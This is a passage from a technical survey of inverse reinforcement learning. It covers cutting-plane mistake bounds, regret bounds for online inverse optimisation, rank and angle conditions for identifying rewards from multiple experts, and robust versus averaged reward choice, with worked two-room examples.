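Using the centroid takes more computation than the ellipsoid algorithm, which stores only a centre and a d × d matrix, because an exact centroid is hard to compute in general. According to *Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves* (2026), if a random walk is used to approximate the centroid, each cut still removes a constant fraction of the volume with high probability. The extra computation is worthwhile if a human's corrections cost more than computer time.

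### Counting the total shortfall instead

Most later progress has been on a related problem, called contextual recommendation or online inverse linear optimisation. In an example from *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021), a navigation service recommends a route and then observes which route the user prefers. The learner is shown the best option after every round, even if its recommendation was good, but is never told how bad a recommendation was. Its performance measure is regret, the total shortfall over all rounds. In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) say that Amin and colleagues' feedback differs from theirs in that the human gives a yes-or-no verdict on the learner's policy.

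This verdict matters to the 2017 proof because every cut follows a loss greater than ε, which preserves the margin around θ*. A learner that can't tell large errors from tiny ones may cut arbitrarily close to θ*, and then the remaining volume has no positive lower bound. Gollapudi and colleagues point out that the usual cutting methods quickly find one plane close to the hidden point but don't guarantee that later planes will be close. Besbes and colleagues show that a learner that always acts on a natural centre of the remaining set can lose a significant amount in every round and learn nothing useful.

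Their own more careful method has regret of order d⁴ ln T over T rounds, and Gollapudi and colleagues reduced this to d ln T by using centroids of slightly enlarged sets. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) achieved the same order with an algorithm whose computation per round doesn't grow with T. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm with regret of order d for any T. An AI system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then reached the best possible order, √d, with a randomised and very slow algorithm. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) achieved the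 same order with a fast deterministic algorithm, whose regret stays below 13√d for any T.

A bound on regret also limits the number of mistakes, because each mistake adds more than ε to the regret. The √d results assume that the hidden reward is a vector of length at most 1, while Amin and colleagues allow a length of up to √d. After rescaling, Gupta and colleagues' bound becomes 13d, which allows 13d/ε mistakes, or 1,300 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. The centroid rule's bound of 80 is much better, and its advantage grows as ε shrinks. But a bound on mistakes doesn't count losses smaller than ε. A learner that loses 0.09 in each of a million tasks makes no mistakes at ε = 0.1, yet its total loss is 90,000. The regret algorithms are the better choice if the total of these small losses matters.

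### One environment with chosen task rewards

Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can set the task rewards but can't change the environment. What it can learn depends on how much the available policies differ. If every policy spends the same share of time in some state, the learner can't find out that state's private reward, whatever task rewards it sets, just as it can't learn how bad lava is from feedback in a maze without lava.

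Their condition is that the policies' occupancies vary in every direction, meaning in every weighted combination of states. An environment's "spread" measures this variation in the direction where it is smallest. Formally, it is the d-th largest singular value of the table of occupancies after subtracting the average policy. If the spread is positive, some sequence of O(d² log(d/ε)) task rewards reduces the error in every state's reward to at most ε√((K − 1)/2)/spread, where K is the number of policies.

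Setting R = −c cancels the learner's estimate, so all policies look equally good to it. Any real difference between them comes from the learner's error, θ* − c. If the error is large, some policy must be worse than another by more than ε, and the learner gets a demonstration if it proposes that policy. In an example with two states and two policies, if one policy spends 90% of its time in the unknown state and the other 10%, the final error is at most 1.25ε. If the shares are 52% and 48%, the error can be 25ε.

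The theorem is less useful than it looks. K usually grows exponentially with the number of states, although the learner can restrict the calculation to a small, varied set of policies. The theorem also guarantees only that some way of breaking ties works. A learner that happens to propose a good policy makes no mistake, so it gets no demonstration.

### Learning from single trajectories

So far the human has judged and demonstrated whole policies. In practice a person sees the learner do a task once, and luck affects how well it goes. In the trajectory version, the human therefore judges individual actions. An action is a mistake if it lowers the expected reward by more than ε even when the learner acts perfectly afterwards.

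The human must then demonstrate from the state where the learner erred, because starting the task again may not help. If the learner mishandled a patch of ice, the human might not meet any ice on the second trip. Comparing the learner's trip with the human's could even mislead. If the learner can make a certain error only next to a prize it rarely reaches, it may still collect more reward on the trips that reveal the error than the human does on an average trip from the start.

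One trajectory is a noisy sample of the human's occupancies, and a cut based on it could discard θ*. The learner therefore collects demonstrations from a batch of mistakes, averages them and makes one cut. The average needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² to be accurate to within a fraction of ε, so the bound on mistakes grows to about d²/ε², ignoring logarithms.

The constants are enormous. The proof needs the average to be within ε/3 of its expected value when a single trajectory can be off by 4. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the inequality it relies on requires about 310,000 mistakes per cut, and some 400 million in total. (The theorem states a batch size thousands of times smaller, which doesn't meet the proof's own requirement. The slip affects the constant but not the order.)

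Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, extend the ellipsoid method to rewards that depend on a context, such as a patient's age and weight. They conclude that the method loses its main advantage when the human provides only trajectories, because the number of samples then grows as 1/ε², as it does for simpler gradient methods. Some of these gradient methods also work with deep neural networks.

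### What the human has to do

Amin and colleagues present their work as one response to reward misspecification, the danger that an AI system will pursue a goal that omits something people care about. They intend θ* to include whatever the task reward omits, including safety concerns. The protocol protects against misspecification only if the human notices every loss greater than ε.

They defend this demand by arguing that the human only has to say whether the loss is too large, not how large it is, and that a loss the human fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. The second argument is weak because the loss depends on θ*, and people care about things they don't notice. A passenger looking at her phone may not see that the car has boxed someone in, but she might be upset to find out. If she doesn't notice, the learner gets no correction, so it can repeat the error indefinitely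 without violating the bound. Belogolovsky and colleagues also doubt that experts can always evaluate a policy's value in real applications.

False alarms can do more lasting damage. If the human rejects a good policy and demonstrates a worse one, the cut can discard θ*, and the algorithm has no way to recover it. The methods in the regret papers require less judgement from the human, although the human has to act in every round. Cai and colleagues assume only that the human's choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, allows worse choices, and the learner's regret relative to the human's actual choices then grows only with the square root of the human's total shortfall.

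The bound also counts all mistakes equally. At the start, when c is zero, a single mistake can cause a loss of up to 2, twenty times a tolerance of 0.1. If the human can inspect a policy before the learner carries it out, a bad proposal wastes only time, but in the trajectory version the human sees the mistake after it has happened.

Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 only raises the ellipsoid bound from 1,065 to about 2,080, but the human would have to detect losses a hundred times smaller. The bound for single trajectories would grow more than ten-thousandfold.

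Amin and colleagues hope that supervision can end once the learner has identified θ*. They prove that if no task could make the learner err again, its estimate must be within ε of θ* in every state. But when someone other than the learner chooses the tasks, a long run without mistakes may only mean that the tasks were familiar, so the human can't tell when it is safe to stop checking.

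## Rolland et al. 2022: when experts in given environments reveal the reward

Often a learner can't choose what it observes. An economist studying what drives firms' investment, for example, must work with existing markets. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) ask when several experts in given environments reveal the reward they share. Their learner can't choose the environments, but it knows more about each expert than Amin and Singh's learner did. The experts are entropy-regularised, and the learner knows the exact probability that each expert takes each action in each state.

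### From action probabilities to equations

An ordinary optimal agent takes the best action every time, whether that action beats the alternative by 0.01 or by 100. Its behaviour therefore gives only inequalities. An entropy-regularised expert gets a bonus for randomness equal to λ times the entropy of its choices. Its best policy takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

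Here V(s) is the value of the state, including future bonuses for randomness, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Given λ, the ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the exact difference in their values. If λ = 1 and the expert takes one action 73% of the time and the other 27%, the first action's value is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A learner that knows λ can therefore find the scale of the reward, which Amin and Singh's learner could not.

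Q(s, a) is the immediate reward r(s, a), which may now depend on the action, plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For each action, let T be the table of transition probabilities (Ng and Russell's Pa). Cao and colleagues solve for the reward and get, for each action,

r = λ ln π + (I − γT)V.

The learner knows everything on the right except V, and the policy does not constrain V. Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can replace V with any list of numbers, one per state, and the resulting reward will produce exactly the observed policy. This is possible because n states and k actions give nk unknown rewards, while the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free.

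Two rewards that fit the same expert therefore differ by (I − γT)w for some list w. This difference, called potential shaping, adds w(s) to the reward in state s and subtracts γ times the expected w of the next state. Each subtracted term cancels the term added at the next step, so the terms sum in expectation to w at the starting state, whatever the agent does.

### The rank test

A second expert gives a second formula for the same reward. Setting the two equal gives, for each action,

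(I − γ₁T¹)V¹ − (I − γ₂T²)V² = λ ln π² − λ ln π¹.

These are nk equations in 2n unknowns, the values of each state to each expert. As in the 2016 paper, a constant added to every reward can never be detected. Cao and colleagues prove that if the equations leave no other freedom, the two experts identify the reward up to a constant. But they state this condition in terms of all possible functions of the state, which makes it hard to check, and their experiments don't check it.

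Rolland and colleagues test whether two experts reveal the reward by calculating the rank of a matrix. For each action, they put I − γ₁T¹ and I − γ₂T² side by side, and then they stack the results. The stacked matrix has 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states, and its rank is the number of independent combinations of the unknowns that the equations determine. The experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1.

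Take the mouse with two rooms, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying always works. Switching always works in environment 1, but only half the time in environment 2. The stacked matrix is:

| Action | V¹, room 1 | V¹, room 2 | V², room 1 | V², room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stay in room 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Switch from room 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
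| Switch from room 2 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 |

A shaping goes undetected only if it changes the reward in the same way in both environments. The rows for staying require the same w in both. Switching from room 1 then changes the reward by w(1) − 0.9w(2) in environment 1 and by 0.55w(1) − 0.45w(2) in environment 2. These are equal only if w(1) = w(2), which makes the change a constant. So the rank is 3, and the learner can identify the reward. If switching always works in both environments, the rows for switching add no constraint, the rank is 2, and the second expert doesn't help.

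The difference affects behaviour. Suppose λ = 1 and a mouse earns 1 for each step it begins in room 2. In environment 1, it chooses the action that leads to room 2 (or keeps it there) 71.1% of the time. A second mouse, which doesn't care where it is but gets 0.9 from choosing that action, chooses it equally often. In environment 2, switching often fails, so the first mouse chooses the action only 69.4% of the time, while the second still chooses it 71.1% of the time.

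Two experts with different discount factors can reveal the reward even when they face the same transitions. Rolland and colleagues show that they do so if and only if the actions' effects differ enough, meaning that the stacked differences between the actions' transition tables have rank |S| − 1. Cao and colleagues had found the same condition for identifying a reward from one expert when the reward depends only on the state. The two rooms meet this condition, so a learner that could rule out rewards that depend on the action, as Amin and Singh do, would need only environment 1.

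### Rewards for arriving

These results require the reward for a given state and action to be the same in every environment. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged under any dynamics. Cao and colleagues credit this result to Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved it in 1999 for ordinary optimal agents.

Suppose a third mouse gets 0.9 whenever a step ends in room 2, whether or not it chose to go there. Compared with the mouse that earns 1 for each step begun in room 2, it receives 0.9 more on entering, 0.1 less for each step it stays, and 1 less on leaving. At a discount factor of 0.9, the entry bonus exactly offsets the later deductions. This holds along every path, so the probability of each path doesn't matter. In environment 2, this mouse also chooses the action 69.4% of the time.

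No set of environments with the same discount factor can distinguish these two mice. A different discount factor could, because the bonus and the deductions would no longer cancel. The 2016 and 2017 papers rule out this problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the state, so arriving somewhere can't be rewarded separately from being there.

### Variables the agent cannot affect

Even when rewards depend only on states and actions, observing any number of experts may leave some ambiguity about the reward. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence, and we add a bonus to the reward for every sunny day. The agent collects the same bonuses whatever it does, so its behaviour doesn't change in either rainy or sunny places.

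Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous, meaning that its next value depends only on its current value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. In each environment, the expected discounted total of future sunshine bonuses is a function w of the weather alone, and shaping by this w adds exactly the bonus to the reward. Each new expert's environment has its own w, so the rank stays too low however many experts are added. An experimenter could reveal the bonus by letting the agent choose between sun and rain, but then the weather would no longer be exogenous.

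A reward can be good enough for a new environment even though the learner hasn't identified it. For example, a mistake about the value of sunshine does no harm if nobody can affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for when the learner's reward is good enough. Adding a third environment to the stacked matrix adds |S| unknowns, the values of its states. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the ambiguity stays the same, so an expert in the third environment would teach the learner nothing. Every reward that fits the first two experts then produces optimal behaviour in the third environment. If the rank rises by more, at least one of those rewards produces suboptimal behaviour there.

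In the two-room example, suppose switching was reliable in both observed environments, so the rank is 2. Adding the environment where switching works half the time raises the rank by 3 instead of 2, to 5. Transfer can fail, for example when a learner mistakes a preference for the room for a preference for the action.

### The experiments

Rolland and colleagues tested their conditions on simulated experts whose exact policies the learner knew. With 18 states, five actions and randomly generated transitions, the rank was 35, the required value, in all 100 runs. This is unsurprising, because there are 90 equations for 36 unknowns, and random transitions are unlikely to produce the coincidences that would lower the rank.

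The next test used a grid of 100 squares in which a move sometimes led to a random neighbouring square, with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. The reward depended on the action as well as the square, with a penalty of 30 for moving right and none for moving up. The learner recovered the reward up to a constant, and did so again when the two experts differed only in their discount factors.

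In the windy gridworld, each state combines a square with one of four wind directions, giving 400 states. The wind pushes the agent one extra step and is exogenous, so the learner never identified the reward. Each additional expert with a different wind distribution reduced the ambiguity, up to the fourth, and a fifth made no difference. The reward learned from four experts produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed is linked to the number of wind directions. That seems likely, since any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination of four independent ones.

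The last test is a standard model of corporate investment. A firm chooses how much to invest, given its capital and its productivity, which fluctuates regardless of what the firm does. With 20 levels of each there are 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799. Two environments that differed only in the volatility of productivity gave a rank of 552. The exogenous variable, productivity, by itself accounts for only 19 of the missing 247. Much of the rest probably arises because investment affects capital in the same way in both environments. Even so, the transfer condition held for a third environment whose volatility parameter was 15 times the higher of the first two.

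Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment, with only the three weights unknown. The test's matrix now had the maximum rank, 803, and the learner recovered the weights (1, 1 and −1) exactly. Even the constant was determined, because no weighted sum of the three quantities is the same in every state. This big improvement comes from the economists' knowledge of what firms care about rather than from the firms' behaviour.

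### When the learner has only demonstrations

A tiny change in a matrix can alter its rank. Cao and colleagues had already warned that a reliable answer requires well-conditioned equations, in which small errors in the data don't produce large errors in the solution. To allow for errors in the transition probabilities, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix to exceed a multiple of the error. In the two-room example this value is 0.042. If the only error is in how often switching works, the guarantee holds when the learner knows that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

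A more serious objection is that the experts' policies may contain errors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with finite demonstrations, two environments can pass the rank test and the learner can still get the reward backwards.

Their example also has two rooms, a discount factor of 0.9 and an expert that earns 1 per step in room 2. In environment A, the next room is room 1 with probability 75%, whatever the expert does. In environment B, the probability is 25%, except that one action in room 1 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But the expert's choices have no effect on the next room in A and almost none in B, so the reversed reward, which penalises room 2, fits A perfectly and B almost perfectly. If β = 0.01, the expert takes the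 special action 49.8% of the time, and an agent with the reversed reward takes it 50.2% of the time. A learner would need to see this choice about 50,000 times before the difference reached two standard errors.

The mistake is costly in a new environment where the agent can stay in room 1 or move to room 2 for good. From room 1, the expert moves with probability 79% at each step, and an agent trained on the reversed reward moves with probability 4%. Averaged over the two starting rooms, the second agent falls short by 4.81, out of a possible 16.2. (The paper's formula for this environment seems to contain a slip, but the reported shortfall matches this version.)

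Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with an angle. Each environment has a space of reward changes that its expert can't reveal, namely the potential shapings. The rank test asks whether two of these spaces share anything besides the constants. Principal angles measure how close they come to doing so. The smallest is always zero, because both spaces contain the constants, so the second-smallest, θ, is the one that matters. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, its policy falls short in any new environment by at most

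ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the reward class and the bonus for randomness, among other things. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large.

In the earlier example, where switching always works or works half the time, θ is only 2.7°. The environments pass the rank test, but the bound is about 900 times as large as it would be at 90° with the same C. This explains why the two mice behaved so similarly, at 71.1% and 69.4%.

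The bound is too loose to use for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. For ordinary entropy, 1/C grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and λ = 1, the product of just two of its factors is about two trillion. 1/C also grows as λ shrinks, because a nearly deterministic expert rarely takes the worse actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the result as a sufficient condition for the worst case and leave open whether the constants can be improved.

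Their experiments support using the angle as a guide, though. Two experts crossed a gridworld, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and the learner was given between a thousand and a million demonstrations. When the winds were stronger, the angle was larger, and the learned reward was closer to the true one and worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions rearranged.

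A single expert can also be enough if the largest angle between its environment and a new one is small. The learned reward then transfers with a small error, because behaviour in either environment leaves nearly the same aspects of the reward undetermined.

### Acting on an ambiguous reward

Later researchers mostly accept that some ambiguity will remain and study how much it matters. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to new environments by adding a bias, which depends on how much the parts of the reward that no observed environment reveals affect behaviour in the new one. This is a graded version of Rolland and colleagues' transfer condition, and the bias disappears when behaviour in the new environment depends only on the parts that the observed ones reveal.

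Observing only one environment can cause a large bias. With a menu of 10 environments that differed from each other about equally, the worst shortfall in new environments was 0.032 when the learner cycled through the menu, but 0.182 when all 100 demonstrations came from one environment.

A learner with only one expert can solve for V by assuming the reward for one action in every state, which supplies the missing number for each state. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an assumption of this kind and study the errors from estimating a reward in one environment and using it in another. They show that solving both problems jointly removes one source of error. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with 2,500 episodes from the expert, the joint method cut the squared error in the estimated state values from 83 to 7, but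 the policy's shortfall fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The method doesn't test the assumption, and Hao and colleagues say that they aren't trying to resolve all the ambiguity in the reward.

Without such an assumption, the learner needs a rule for choosing among policies that are optimal under different consistent rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall over all consistent rewards. If that shortfall is still too large, the learner needs more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

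Planning for the worst case can lead to a poor choice when that case is unlikely. Suppose two rewards are consistent with the observed behaviour. Option A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, B is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second, and C is worth 6 under both. The cautious choice is C, which is at most 4 worse than the best option. But if the first reward is nine times as plausible as the second, A is worth 9 on average, compared with 6 for C.

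Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, take the average instead. This is easier to compute because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the best average value is the optimal policy for the average reward. The hard part is deciding how plausible each reward is. Even treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some expert policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli construct weightings that treat the expert's possible policies evenly, and derive formulas for the resulting average rewards. Treating the policies evenly is a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence about what the expert wants.
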